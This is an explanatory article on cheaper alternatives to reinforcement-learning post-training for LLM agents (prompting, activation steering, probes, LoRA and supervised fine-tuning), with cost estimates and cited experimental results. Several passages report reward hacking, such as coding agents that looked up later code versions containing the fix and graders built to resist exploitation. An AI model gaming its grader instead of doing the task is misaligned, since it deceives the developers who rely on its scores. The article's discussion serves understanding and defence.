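# Activation steering, probes and light fine-tuning as cheaper ways to change an LLM agent's behaviour

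## Where can an agent's behaviour be changed?

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a web search or a file editor and reading what they return, until its task is done. Developers often want an agent to behave differently, for instance to ask before it deletes a file, or to stop searching the web for things it could answer directly. They mostly do this with reinforcement-learning post-training (RL post-training). The agent attempts many tasks, and a training program adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) to make the attempts that scored well more likely. This requires a very large number of attempts, and software to run and grade them. Cheaper methods act on different parts of the system.

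### One step of an agent

*Tool use*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a popular library for running open models, gives a small example. In the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any user's message, a developer tells the model to act as a weather bot and use the units of the place the user asks about. The developer also supplies a list of tools, with each function's name, arguments and a short description. One function looks up the current temperature for a location in a given unit. A user then asks how warm it is in Paris.

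Software joins the system prompt, the tool list and the message into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model receives them, with special marker tokens to show where each part starts. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, and that it performs drastically worse if the developer uses the wrong markers.

The forward pass comes next. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses a token's vector and those of earlier tokens to compute an update, which it adds to that token's vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.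 Software then picks one, and the process repeats for the next token.

In the Paris example, the model's first token is a marker that opens a tool call. The model then writes the function's name and the arguments "Paris, France" and "celsius", although the user mentioned neither the country nor the unit. Outside software has to parse this text, run the function and append the result, the string "22", to the sequence. The model then runs again on the longer sequence and writes that it is 22°C in Paris. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, from the documentation for its Claude models, describes the same division of labour, in which the model emits a structured request and either the developer's code or Anthropic's servers execute it. On a longer task, this loop repeats until the model produces a reply with no tool call or something else stops it.

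*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), with its written-out reasoning switched off. In this setup, the model calls a tool if its first token is the tool-call marker and answers directly if that token is ordinary text. A broad behaviour such as using tools too much therefore depends, at each step, on the probability of one token. A developer can shift that probability by changing the text in the context, the weights or the activations. *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) divides the field the same way.

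### Changing the text

Gong and colleagues changed only the verb in coding requests, so that "write" a function became "discuss" a function. The model's first token then changed from the tool-call marker to ordinary text. They kept only the pairs of prompts in which this happened, so the experiment shows that one word can change the model's behaviour, but not how often it does. A better measure of the effect's size comes from held-out coding tasks, where the model's average probability of opening a tool call was 0.85 when the request was neutrally worded and 0.004 when it used a verb like "discuss". In the developer's part of the prompt, the template that shows the model how to format a tool call was enough by itself to raise the probability close to one, whatever the verb.

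Every customer of every model can make changes of this kind, since they require only a prompt. The text also works better when it matches the model's earlier training. Anthropic, for example, publishes descriptions for a few common tools, such as a file editor. It says Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, because Claude was trained on thousands of successful attempts that used those exact descriptions.

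### Changing the weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts a model's weights to make each token of an example output more probable given the tokens before it. For an agent, an example might be the full transcript of a successful task, including tool calls. When the examples are the actions of an expert or an overseer, SFT is usually called behaviour cloning.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model by adjusting far fewer numbers. It freezes the original weights and trains only pairs of thin matrices, whose products are added to those weights. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all 16.8 million entries, while a LoRA of rank 16 adjusts 131,072 numbers, under 1 per cent as many. Developers can use LoRA with SFT or RL.

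RL post-training needs a grader but no example solutions. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. The rollouts take place in an environment, which consists of the software, the data and the grader. Barber and Denain, who gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, explain that the common algorithms learn by comparing attempts. If two of eight rollouts pass, the update makes the steps taken in those two more likely and the steps taken in the other six less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, their scores don't differ, so the task provides no signal. SFT can work with a single good transcript. RL also introduces the risk of reward hacking, where the agent scores well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task as intended. One of their interviewees mentioned coding agents that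 looked up later versions of the code, which already contained the fix.

Anyone who has a model's weights can use any of these methods. Customers of a closed model can use only what its provider offers, and the provider can withdraw options. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs. However, Tessl, a software vendor, wrote after the announcement that managed fine-tuning was still available for Gemini through Google's cloud service and for Claude through Amazon's.

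### Changing or reading the activations

A steering vector is a direction added to the model's activations during the forward pass to make some behaviour more or less likely. A multiplier called the steering strength (written alpha) scales the vector. The weights and the prompt stay unchanged. Developers commonly compute the vector by subtracting the model's average activation on one set of prompts from its average on a contrasting set.

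Gong and colleagues built a steering vector from 300 of their verb pairs and applied it at one layer, at the last position of the prompt. In the held-out pairs, adding the vector made the model call a tool on every "discuss" request, and subtracting it stopped the call on every "write" request. The vector can therefore change the same decision as the verb. It had less effect on τ²-Bench, a benchmark that tests agents in customer-service conversations over many turns. Adding it produced a tool call at 70 per cent of the points where the model would have written text, and subtracting it removed 36.7 per cent of the calls the model would have made.

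A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that developers train on labelled activations to predict some property of the input or the upcoming output. For example, *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a tool call the model has just written is wrong. A probe only reads activations, so it doesn't change the agent's behaviour by itself, but developers can combine it with steering and steer only when the probe's score passes a threshold. This is called probe-gated steering.

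Two measures of a probe's quality are its false positive rate and its AUC. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the property on which the probe fires anyway. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random case with the property above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. AUC can be calculated without choosing a threshold, but a deployed probe needs one, and a probe with a good AUC can still have a false positive rate too high to be usable for an agent. If a probe fires wrongly on 2 per cent of harmless steps and the errors are independent, an agent that takes 50 harmless steps has a 64 per cent chance of setting it off at least once.

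The main obstacle is access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses terms for levels of access that are now common. With black-box access, a user can send queries and see outputs. White-box access adds access to the activations and the ability to fine-tune, and grey-box access covers partial views in between. The paper is about outside safety evaluators, but an ordinary customer who reaches a model through an API (an interface for sending requests to someone else's computers) normally has only black-box access and can neither steer nor probe the model.

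Running a model oneself does not guarantee access to its activations. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *vLLM Hook v1* that the standard version of vLLM, a major open-source program for serving models, does not let users read or modify activations. They wrote a plug-in that allows both. Conversely, Neuronpedia, a website for studying the insides of models, lets visitors steer a selection of open models that it hosts, without running them themselves.

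Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under assumptions they consider realistic, almost surely no prompt reproduces the activations of a steered model. They also searched for such prompts in three open models and found none. An API customer may still be able to get the same behaviour with a prompt, because different internal states can lead to the same output, as the verb and the vector did in Qwen3-8B. The proof leaves open how close a good prompt can come in practice.

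### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Nearly every current chat model can call a tool, ask a question or refuse. When an agent does these things at the wrong moments, the developer needs to change when the model uses an ability it already has. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call this elicitation. They use creation for giving a model an ability it lacks, such as operating an accounting program whose logic is unfamiliar to it. They distinguish the two by what the model can produce in practice within a finite number of attempts. Some behaviours appear on almost every attempt, and some appear once in a hundred. Others require a series of steps, each so unlikely that ordinary sampling never completes the series.

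It is tempting to assume that SFT elicits and RL teaches. Li and Liu argue that the labels do not settle it. SFT on transcripts from a stronger model can pass on behaviour that the weaker one would not have produced by itself. RL, meanwhile, often includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and the best possible result under that penalty has a simple form:

q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y) / β)

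Here p₀ is the starting model's probability of giving output y to prompt x, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty and q is the probability after training. Training multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose a good output has probability 0.01, a bad one has 0.99, and the good one earns one more point of reward. The good output becomes the more likely of the two once β drops below about 0.22, which can look like a new skill from outside. If the good output starts at one in a trillion, it could still become more likely under the formula at a small enough β, but no realistic number of rollouts would contain it, so it would never be rewarded. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees use a rule of thumb to the same effect. They want tasks on which the model succeeds at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, or at least once in 64 or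 128 rollouts.

Researchers dispute how far RL goes beyond this in practice. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes two findings from 2025 that seem to conflict. In one, RL-trained models beat their base models on the first attempt, but the base models often caught up given enough attempts. In the other, a model had the component skills but had not seen them combined, and RL taught it combinations that transferred to new tasks. Both can be true, because the models started from different states. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) takes the middle position that RL mostly sharpens reasoning the base model already has, although prolonged RL can extend it.

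The distinction matters more for the cheaper methods, since they have less room to add anything. Some evidence suggests that many tool-use faults are failures of elicitation. Probes in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) predicted, before the model had written a word, whether it would fail a task without a tool, with AUCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. The information was there even when the model's output did not reflect it. Cui and Chen found a corresponding limit on steering. Their vectors improved results on all 15 tests of bias, morality and alignment, but on three tests of knowledge and reasoning the gains were negligible or inconsistent for two of the three models. These were question-answering tests with no tools or agent loop, so they are only a rough guide to agents.

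### What counts as better

The obvious way to compare the methods is by total cost. This includes building environments or collecting examples, the training run itself, testing the changed agent, and perhaps paying for extra computation on every later request.

The comparison also has to cover reliability on new inputs, because a method is of little use if it works only on inputs like those it was built from. Gong and colleagues' vector, for example, lost much of its effect between short coding prompts and long conversations.

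The change also has to meet its behavioural or safety goal without causing damage elsewhere. For example, stopping an agent from ever calling a tool would prevent harmful calls but make the agent useless. Under Cui and Chen's standard, the target score must rise by a meaningful amount, and no score that the developer wants to protect may fall by more than a set tolerance. They tested their steered models on MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects, and most vectors barely changed the scores. But the vectors for truthfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) lowered accuracy substantially. Those two tasks make up the alignment group, where steering had produced its largest gain, 34.8 per cent.

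## What does reinforcement-learning post-training of an agent cost?

A developer who post-trains an agent with RL pays to generate the rollouts, update the weights, and build or buy the tasks and environments. A run that fails, or that only serves to find good settings, costs about as much as the one that works. Afterwards the developer has to test the agent again, since training may have changed more than the target behaviour. Published figures range from under $100 for training one small open model to an estimated $2,400 of computing per task at the frontier.

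### Why generating rollouts takes so much of the computing

Generating text is slower than updating the weights for the same amount of arithmetic on the same chips. An update can process thousands of tokens at once because the whole rollout already exists. During generation, each token depends on the one before it, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for every new token. Generating many rollouts in parallel reduces the gap but doesn't eliminate it. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm used in most of the runs below, also learns by comparing rollouts of the same task, so it needs several before it can learn anything from that task.

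Most published totals combine the compute used to generate transcripts with the compute used to train on them. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained small Qwen3 models to call tools in simulated services, reports the two separately for its supervised stage. A 30-billion-parameter model wrote the example transcripts, at about 20 GPU-hours per 1,000 (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). At that rate, the project's 1,622 transcripts would have taken about 32 GPU-hours to generate, compared with about 10 to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model on them three times, so generation would account for roughly three quarters of the total. This share is a rough figure, because the same appendix lists six minutes of GPU time per transcript, which would push it above 90 per cent. Generation's share may be larger in RL, where the trainer usually discards a rollout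 after one or a few updates.

RL training takes more compute when episodes are long. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models to fix bugs in code repositories. They ran eight rollouts per task, each lasting up to 35 turns with a shell command in every turn. Their baseline run went through 8,000 tasks three times, for a total of 192,000 rollouts, and used about 288 GPU-hours. The RL run in *EnvFactory* used only about 20 GPU-hours for roughly 370,000 rollouts. Its model was half the size, but its rollouts were also shorter, each covering one conversation turn of about three steps.

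Tool calls also leave chips idle, because the model can't continue until outside software returns a result. In the simplest training loop, the update can't start until the slowest rollout in the batch (the straggler) has finished. Xu, Li and colleagues used batches of 16 tasks, or 128 rollouts, and their run works out at just under three minutes per update. One rollout that hung for another three minutes on a slow test suite could double the length of that step while most of the hardware did nothing. Some agents need far more time. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) set limits of 15 and 17 minutes per attempt for the browser and household-task agents in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*. Cutting off slow rollouts wastes the tokens already generated, and starting the next batch early means training on attempts from a slightly out-of-date model.

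RL can also lengthen episodes during training. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO raised the average number of turns in customer-service conversations from 10.5 to 13.4 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 10.0 to 12.7 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The developer pays for the extra turns both during training and after deployment.

### Mechanize's estimate for a frontier model

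Frontier developers rarely publish what a run costs, so outsiders have to estimate. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, did this for Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments. They started from the price of xAI's Grok 4, which was then $15 per million output tokens. A chip that is generating rollouts can't serve paying customers, so they treat that price as what the lab gives up. They assume rollouts of 500,000 tokens and 64 rollouts per task, a number they attribute to the training of DeepSeek-R1:

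500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

This is the cost of using one task in one training run. Labs reuse tasks across research and production runs, and five uses bring the total to $2,400.

The 500,000 is a projection. Erdil and colleagues put the average transcript on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, at about 20,000 tokens, and the frontier tasks they were seeing in August 2025 at about 100,000. They multiplied by five because Epoch AI had observed transcripts growing about fivefold a year. Since the formula is a plain product, every other input matters just as much:

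| Tokens per rollout | 64 rollouts, one use | 64 rollouts, five uses | 8 rollouts, five uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $19.20 | $96 | $12 |
| 100,000 | $96 | $480 | $60 |
| 500,000 | $480 | $2,400 | $300 |

*EnvFactory* and Xu, Li and colleagues used eight rollouts per task for their small models. The cost estimate differs by a factor of 200 between that setting and Mechanize's assumptions, even if the assumed price stays the same.

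The price is also questionable, because it includes xAI's margin and measures the lab's loss only if customers would have bought those tokens. If running the hardware costs a third as much, the $2,400 becomes $800. Tool results make up much of an agent's transcript, and providers normally charge less for these tokens because the model reads them rather than writes them. But the calculation leaves out the weight updates and the model's rereading of the growing transcript at every step, both of which would raise the figure.

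Mechanize, which has an interest in a high figure, uses it to argue that a lab spending $2,400 on computing for a task would be foolish to save money by using a $100 task, because a bad task wastes the computing. It predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The argument is reasonable where the inputs hold, but in the top right corner of the table the computing costs only $12, too little to justify an expensive task.

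### Prices of tasks and environments

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed put the cost of a task at roughly $200 to $2,000, somewhat below Mechanize's forecast of a "few thousand". One founder said $20,000 would be rare but possible. In the interviews, that figure came up for especially complex software engineering.

The environment can cost extra. Barber and Denain cite the research firm SemiAnalysis, which puts the price of a website replica at about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. Such an environment can hold hundreds of tasks. If each held 200, the website replica would add $100 to the cost of each task and the product copy would add $1,500. Coding environments more often hold a single task, because setting up a repository is fairly cheap. A lab that wants exclusive use pays four to five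 times as much.

Contracts for environments often run to six or seven figures a quarter. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Barber and Denain still expect spending on computing to far exceed the market for environments. They compare that market with a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, which covers all of OpenAI's research and development, not only RL.

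Language models can also build environments, at a much lower price. In *EnvFactory*, one agent looks up how real services work, another writes a small database and the tools that act on it, and a third tests the result and sends back error reports. The project produced 85 environments containing 842 tools. Each environment took about 223,000 tokens, which would cost $3.35 even if every token were billed at Grok 4's output price. These environments are modest Python programs and can't replace a working copy of Slack. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many AI-written website clones are too buggy to be useful.

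### What small training runs used

Researchers who train small open models publish the number of chip-hours they used. The chips differ in speed, so the rows below are only roughly comparable.

| Work | Model and task | Hardware | GPU-hours for RL | GPU-hours for other training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Li and colleagues | 8B models, fixing bugs in code | 4 H200 | about 288 per run | not given |
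| *EnvFactory* | Qwen3-4B, calling tools in simulated services | 8 GPUs with 80 GB each | about 20 | SFT: about 10, plus about 20 per 1,000 transcripts |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and 8B, retail service and app tasks | 4 A100 | 41.2, all runs together | self-distillation: 11.8 to 20.3, all runs together |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, using websites | H20 | 38.0 | SFT: 29.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, household tasks in text | H20 | 54.0 | SFT: 12.2 |

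These runs are inexpensive. Zhao and colleagues price an H20 at $2 an hour, so training across both of their benchmarks costs $84 in total for SFT and $184 for RL. The largest run in the table would cost about $1,150 at $4 an hour.

The $84 and $184 figures need qualifying. On the website tasks, the method that Zhao and colleagues list as RL generates eight rollouts per task, takes the most common answer as correct, drops unsuitable attempts and fine-tunes on the rest. This is rejection sampling followed by a LoRA update, which is simpler than GRPO. On the household tasks, RL started from the SFT-trained model, so reaching that result took 66 GPU-hours, not 54. SFT also had an advantage on the website tasks, because it used 9,415 ready-made examples and the cost of collecting them isn't included.

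Guo and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because every run uses LoRA. Their 41.2 hours for GRPO cover two models on two benchmarks, so a run took about ten hours at most on average. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions it makes when given an action's outcome, took 29 to 49 per cent as much time. The next section examines whether this saving reduces quality.

The gap was wider in a project that didn't involve agents, *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which trained two chat models to reason in Cantonese. RL took 1,697 GPU-hours, six times the 283 that SFT and training on preferred answers took together. One of the main differences between RL and SFT is that RL has to generate its own training text, but the stages also used different data, so the ratio doesn't isolate the compute used for generation.

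The gains were sometimes modest. The stronger of the two starting models in Xu, Li and colleagues' study had already been through specialised training for coding agents. Plain GRPO raised the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs it could fix from 26.6 to 28.0 per cent, or seven more bugs out of 500, at about 200 GPU-hours per percentage point. In *EnvFactory*, SFT raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average over four benchmarks from 24.1 to 27.3, and RL then raised it to 30.8. RL without SFT gave smaller and less stable gains, so a developer should expect to pay for both.

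### Runs and tasks that come to nothing

All of these totals leave out some of the computing the projects used. Zhao and colleagues leave out discarded development runs, and Guo and colleagues leave out their additional experiments. Both also leave out the final evaluation. Xu, Li and colleagues state that each extra experiment used about as much computing as a main run. For the coding agent, they trained two models with two methods, then tried two more settings for the weight of an added training signal, which makes at least six runs and about 1,730 GPU-hours. With the weight set too high, the agent fixed 20.0 per cent of the bugs in a second test set, down from 21.0 per cent before any RL.

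Money also goes on tasks whose rollouts all pass or all fail, since these teach the model nothing. If the agent's chance of passing is p and there are G independent rollouts, the probability of this is:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing a task, all the rollouts in a group of eight fail 85 per cent of the time, so most groups are wasted. Raising the group to 64 rollouts lowers this to 27 per cent but multiplies the cost of each group by eight. On Mechanize's assumptions, every group that still fails costs $480 and does not change the model. Very easy tasks have the same problem. If the chance of passing is 95 per cent, all eight rollouts pass in two thirds of groups.

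Developers therefore have to keep measuring how hard the tasks are for the current model. One person told Barber and Denain that a good mix might include tasks with success rates of 0, 5 and 30 per cent, because the model may become able to learn from the impossible ones after some training. Developers might drop a task once its success rate reaches around 70 per cent. A task that no rollout solves might also be broken. To check, developers need another person to solve it without seeing the answer, which adds the cost of skilled labour.

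### Graders that an agent can game

Reward hacking makes the grader one of the more expensive parts of an environment. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. The first version of a grader can usually be exploited, so its builders have to run a capable model against it, read the high-scoring attempts, close the loophole and start again. One founder said this takes "many many iterations". If nobody notices a loophole until after training, the developer has paid for a full run that made cheating more likely. Probes may offer another way to notice such loopholes, which a later section discusses.

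Grading is hard even when the agent isn't cheating, because there is often more than one right way to do a task. Two look-ups may work in either order, for example, and a search limit of 10 may be as good as one of 20. *EnvFactory* combines three measures:

R = α · R_traj + (1 − α) · R_state − γ · P_length

R_traj is high when the agent's tool calls match a reference solution, R_state is high when the database ends up as it should, and P_length is a penalty for long series of calls. (α here is a weight, not a steering strength.) Matching the reference can penalise a valid alternative, while checking only the database misses steps that just read information, since reading doesn't change the database. The project tried five values of α and got its best result, 41.4 per cent on a test of multi-turn tool use, with equal weights. Using either measure alone gave worse results. Comparing graders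 this way means retraining the model for each one, so a poorly understood goal takes extra computing as well as staff time.

### Unintended changes and retesting

RL rewards whatever raises the score, which can also change other behaviour. After plain GRPO on coding tasks, the stronger model in Xu, Li and colleagues' study became worse at finding a planted fact in a long text, with recall falling from 68.3 to 65.5 per cent. Guo and colleagues measured another unintended change, longer customer-service conversations.

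The damage is sometimes narrow. In the same experiments by Guo and colleagues, GRPO left the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU almost unchanged (59.60 before, 59.61 after), and its score on a test of instruction following fell by less than half a point. SFT can also do damage. The 8-billion-parameter model in *EnvFactory* fell from 21.9 to 12.3 per cent on telecom conversations during SFT, and RL then recovered about one point. The same model's score on airline conversations rose from 32 to 44 per cent over the whole of training, so an average would have hidden the loss.

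A developer can find such changes only by testing for them, which means generating more rollouts. Guo and colleagues gave each model four attempts at every retail task and repeated each experiment three times, which makes 12 conversations per task for every method they compared. Conversational tests also require a simulated user. *EnvFactory* used a second, larger language model to play the customer and a grader, which adds to the cost. None of these general tests would show whether a coding agent still asks before it deletes a file, so a developer who cares about that has to write a separate test and run it after every training run.

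### How the bill changes with scale

For a small open model with free public tasks, RL is inexpensive. The six coding runs described above would together cost about $6,900 at $4 per GPU-hour, probably less than the salaries of the people running them. In the runs by Zhao and colleagues, RL used from 28 per cent more GPU-hours than SFT to over four times as many. SFT can use more than RL when a developer has to produce the examples first. In *EnvFactory*, SFT took about 42 GPU-hours including writing the transcripts, while the RL run took about 20. RL also needs people who can keep a training loop with live tools running.

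A company that wants to train an agent for its own product can't use public tasks. One website replica at $20,000 and 100 tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would cost between $40,000 and $220,000 in total, or 35 to 190 times as much as the largest run in the table. Most of this expense is the environment, so a cheaper training algorithm would hardly change the total. Steering or a better prompt would avoid only part of the cost, because the company would still need a realistic environment to test the agent in. It could use fewer tasks, however, and the grader would not need to be as hard to exploit, because no model would be trained against it over thousands of attempts.

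At the frontier, computing can cost more than the tasks. With Mechanize's inputs, computing for 10,000 tasks over five runs would cost $24 million, while the tasks themselves would cost $2 million to $20 million at the interviewees' prices. With rollouts of 100,000 tokens in groups of eight, computing for the same 10,000 tasks would cost only $600,000, which is less than the price of the tasks.

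## How close do cheaper training and better prompts come to reinforcement learning?

Each of these methods reduces a different part of the work that RL requires. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed to update the weights. Supervised fine-tuning can work without live rollouts, distillation replaces the grader with a second model, and prompt optimisation does not change the weights. The developer still has to test the agent at the end with any of these methods.

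### LoRA makes the update smaller

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W' = W + γBA

Training changes only A and B, so W and γ stay fixed. If W is N × N, then B is N × R and A is R × N, where R is the rank. Together, A and B contain 2 × N × R numbers. The first section's count of 131,072 trained numbers comes from N = 4,096 and R = 16, and rank 1 would need only 8,192.

The saving in arithmetic is much smaller than these counts suggest. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) works it out for one token passing through one such layer. Ordinary training takes N² multiplications for the forward pass, N² to send the error signal back to earlier layers and N² to find how each weight should change, or 3N² in total. LoRA still needs the first two, because the frozen matrix takes part in both. It replaces the third with work on two thin matrices, which brings the total to

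2N² + 6NR

With N = 4,096 and R = 16, this is 33.9 million multiplications instead of 50.3 million, or 67 per cent.

Memory is the bigger saving. Ordinary training stores several extra numbers for every weight, often at higher precision, and usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model. LoRA stores the extra numbers only for A and B, so it needs little more hardware than running the model. *Tina* (2025), for example, used GRPO with a LoRA of rank 32 to train 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models on two GPUs. A single server can also hold many LoRAs and apply a different one to each customer's requests.

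LoRA seems to make this saving with little or no loss of quality when it is used in RL, at least in mathematics. Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers a fine-tuning service, trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems and found that LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, even at rank 1. The company attributes this to how little information RL provides, about one bit per rollout's score. One of its runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA across the whole model has 3 million trainable parameters. In SFT, every token of an example carries information, so a small LoRA can lack the capacity to learn a large dataset.

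The result depends on two settings. The developer has to add LoRA to all the matrices in each layer, because adding it only to the attention matrices worked worse, even with the same number of trained parameters. The best learning rate was about ten times the one for ordinary training. Hugging Face's guide of the same title, *LoRA Without Regret*, explains how to reproduce the experiments with the company's free training library.

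However, LoRA doesn't reduce the computing needed to generate rollouts. If generation takes three quarters of a run's computing and updates take the rest, cutting the computing for updates by a third lowers the total by only about 8 per cent. The developer also still needs the same environment and grader, and still spends computing on groups in which every rollout fails.

### How few numbers RL needs

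If RL supplies so little information, even a rank-1 LoRA may be larger than necessary. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one steering vector per layer with RL and froze everything else. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers, the same size as a rank-16 LoRA on a single matrix. The model attempts maths problems and RL adjusts the vectors to make the correct attempts more likely, whereas Gong and colleagues computed their vector from pairs of prompts.

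The table shows accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on MATH, a harder set. Each model was trained and tested on problems from the same set.

| Model and test | Before RL | All weights | One vector per layer | LoRA, rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 0.6 | 78.9 | 73.8 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 29.3 | 86.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.1 | 76.5 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
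| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 1.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 28.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.8 | 27.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 32.5 | 52.4 | 50.8 | 50.4 |

The vectors achieved most of the gain in every row, but in six of the eight rows they scored 2 to 7 points lower than training all the weights did.

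Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number much further with a method they call TinyLoRA. It breaks the frozen matrix into its main directions and trains a short list of numbers, v, that controls how to recombine them:

W' = W + U S (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … ) Vᵀ

U, S and V come from W, and the P matrices are random and fixed, so training only sets the v's. Many layers can share the same v's, so the whole model can have as few as 13 trained numbers, or even one. With 13, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 per cent on GSM8K, and with 120 it reached 95 per cent. SFT reached only 83 per cent with 13 and 84 per cent with 120. Morris and colleagues think SFT does worse because it has to fit every token of the example, including the irrelevant ones, whereas RL learns only from the score.

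Finding the 13 numbers took a lot of compute. Each run went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, a total of 90,000 rollouts. For each size of update, the researchers also tried seven learning rates with three random seeds. Training very few parameters saves storage and some memory but barely reduces the compute needed for the rollouts, which is the main part of the total.

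### Does this mean RL only elicits?

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, as much as 26 letters of plain text. This is far too little to store the rules of arithmetic, so most of the ability must have been in the model before training. Sinii and colleagues also conclude that RL amplifies existing skills, but their argument is weaker because it assumes that a steering vector can only amplify features the model already has, which is close to what they want to show.

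Some of the improvement from RL may have been trivial. In Sinii and colleagues' experiments, the reward counted an answer only if the model put it inside a particular marker. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.1 per cent on GSM8K before training, while the instruction-tuned version scored 66.0. Much of the base model's improvement could therefore have come from learning the format. Morris and colleagues report two different starting scores for the same untrained Qwen model, 76 per cent in one set-up and 88.2 in another. After training 13 parameters, it scored about 91 or 92 in both. The gain was 15 points from the lower starting score and under 4 from the higher one, and a better prompt might have produced some of the larger gain.

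Qwen needed fewer trained parameters than Llama at every size, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Small updates recovered less of the gain when there was more to learn. For Qwen2.5-7B-Math, RL on all parameters raised the average over six maths tests from 37.2 to 59.5 per cent. Training 196 parameters raised it to 43.7, or 29 per cent of the full gain, and training about 100,000 raised it to 55.0.

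A small update can also change how a model combines its existing skills. A few bits may be enough to make it combine them in an order it would almost never have tried, as in the experiment on new combinations that *Primitives and Paths* describes. Whether this counts as eliciting or teaching depends partly on how those terms are defined.

None of these experiments involved tools. They make it plausible that a small change could get an agent to ask before deleting a file, since the model can already ask questions. They give much less reason to think that 13 numbers, or one vector per layer, would be enough for an agent to learn an unfamiliar accounting program.

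### Training on transcripts that already exist

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the agent on successful transcripts that a person, a stronger model or the agent itself has already produced, so it doesn't need live rollouts. Training doesn't run any tools or leave chips idle while slow attempts finish. A grader may still help choose the transcripts, but the agent doesn't search for the grader's weaknesses over thousands of attempts. However, if a transcript that includes cheating ends up in the training data, SFT will teach the agent to cheat in the same way.

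The main weakness of training on successful transcripts is that they mostly show situations that a competent agent gets into. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) explains that a student model that makes an early mistake its teacher never makes can drift further from anything it saw in training. Suppose an agent errs on 2 per cent of steps in familiar situations and, in the worst case, gets every step wrong after its first error. Over 35 steps it would make about 10 errors on average, compared with 0.7 if it always recovered immediately.

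In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SFT raised the success rate on website tasks from 25.0 to 32.9 per cent but lowered it on household tasks from 66.4 to 58.5 per cent. Training the household agent further with RL then raised its success rate to 73.5 per cent. The experiment doesn't show whether the fall after SFT was caused by drift or by examples that suited the model badly.

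SFT can also erase behaviour that the developer wanted to keep. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own internal documents, and the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 85 to 45 per cent. When ordinary chat made up 30 per cent of the training data, the score fell only to 79 per cent. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still lost some of its earlier behaviour.

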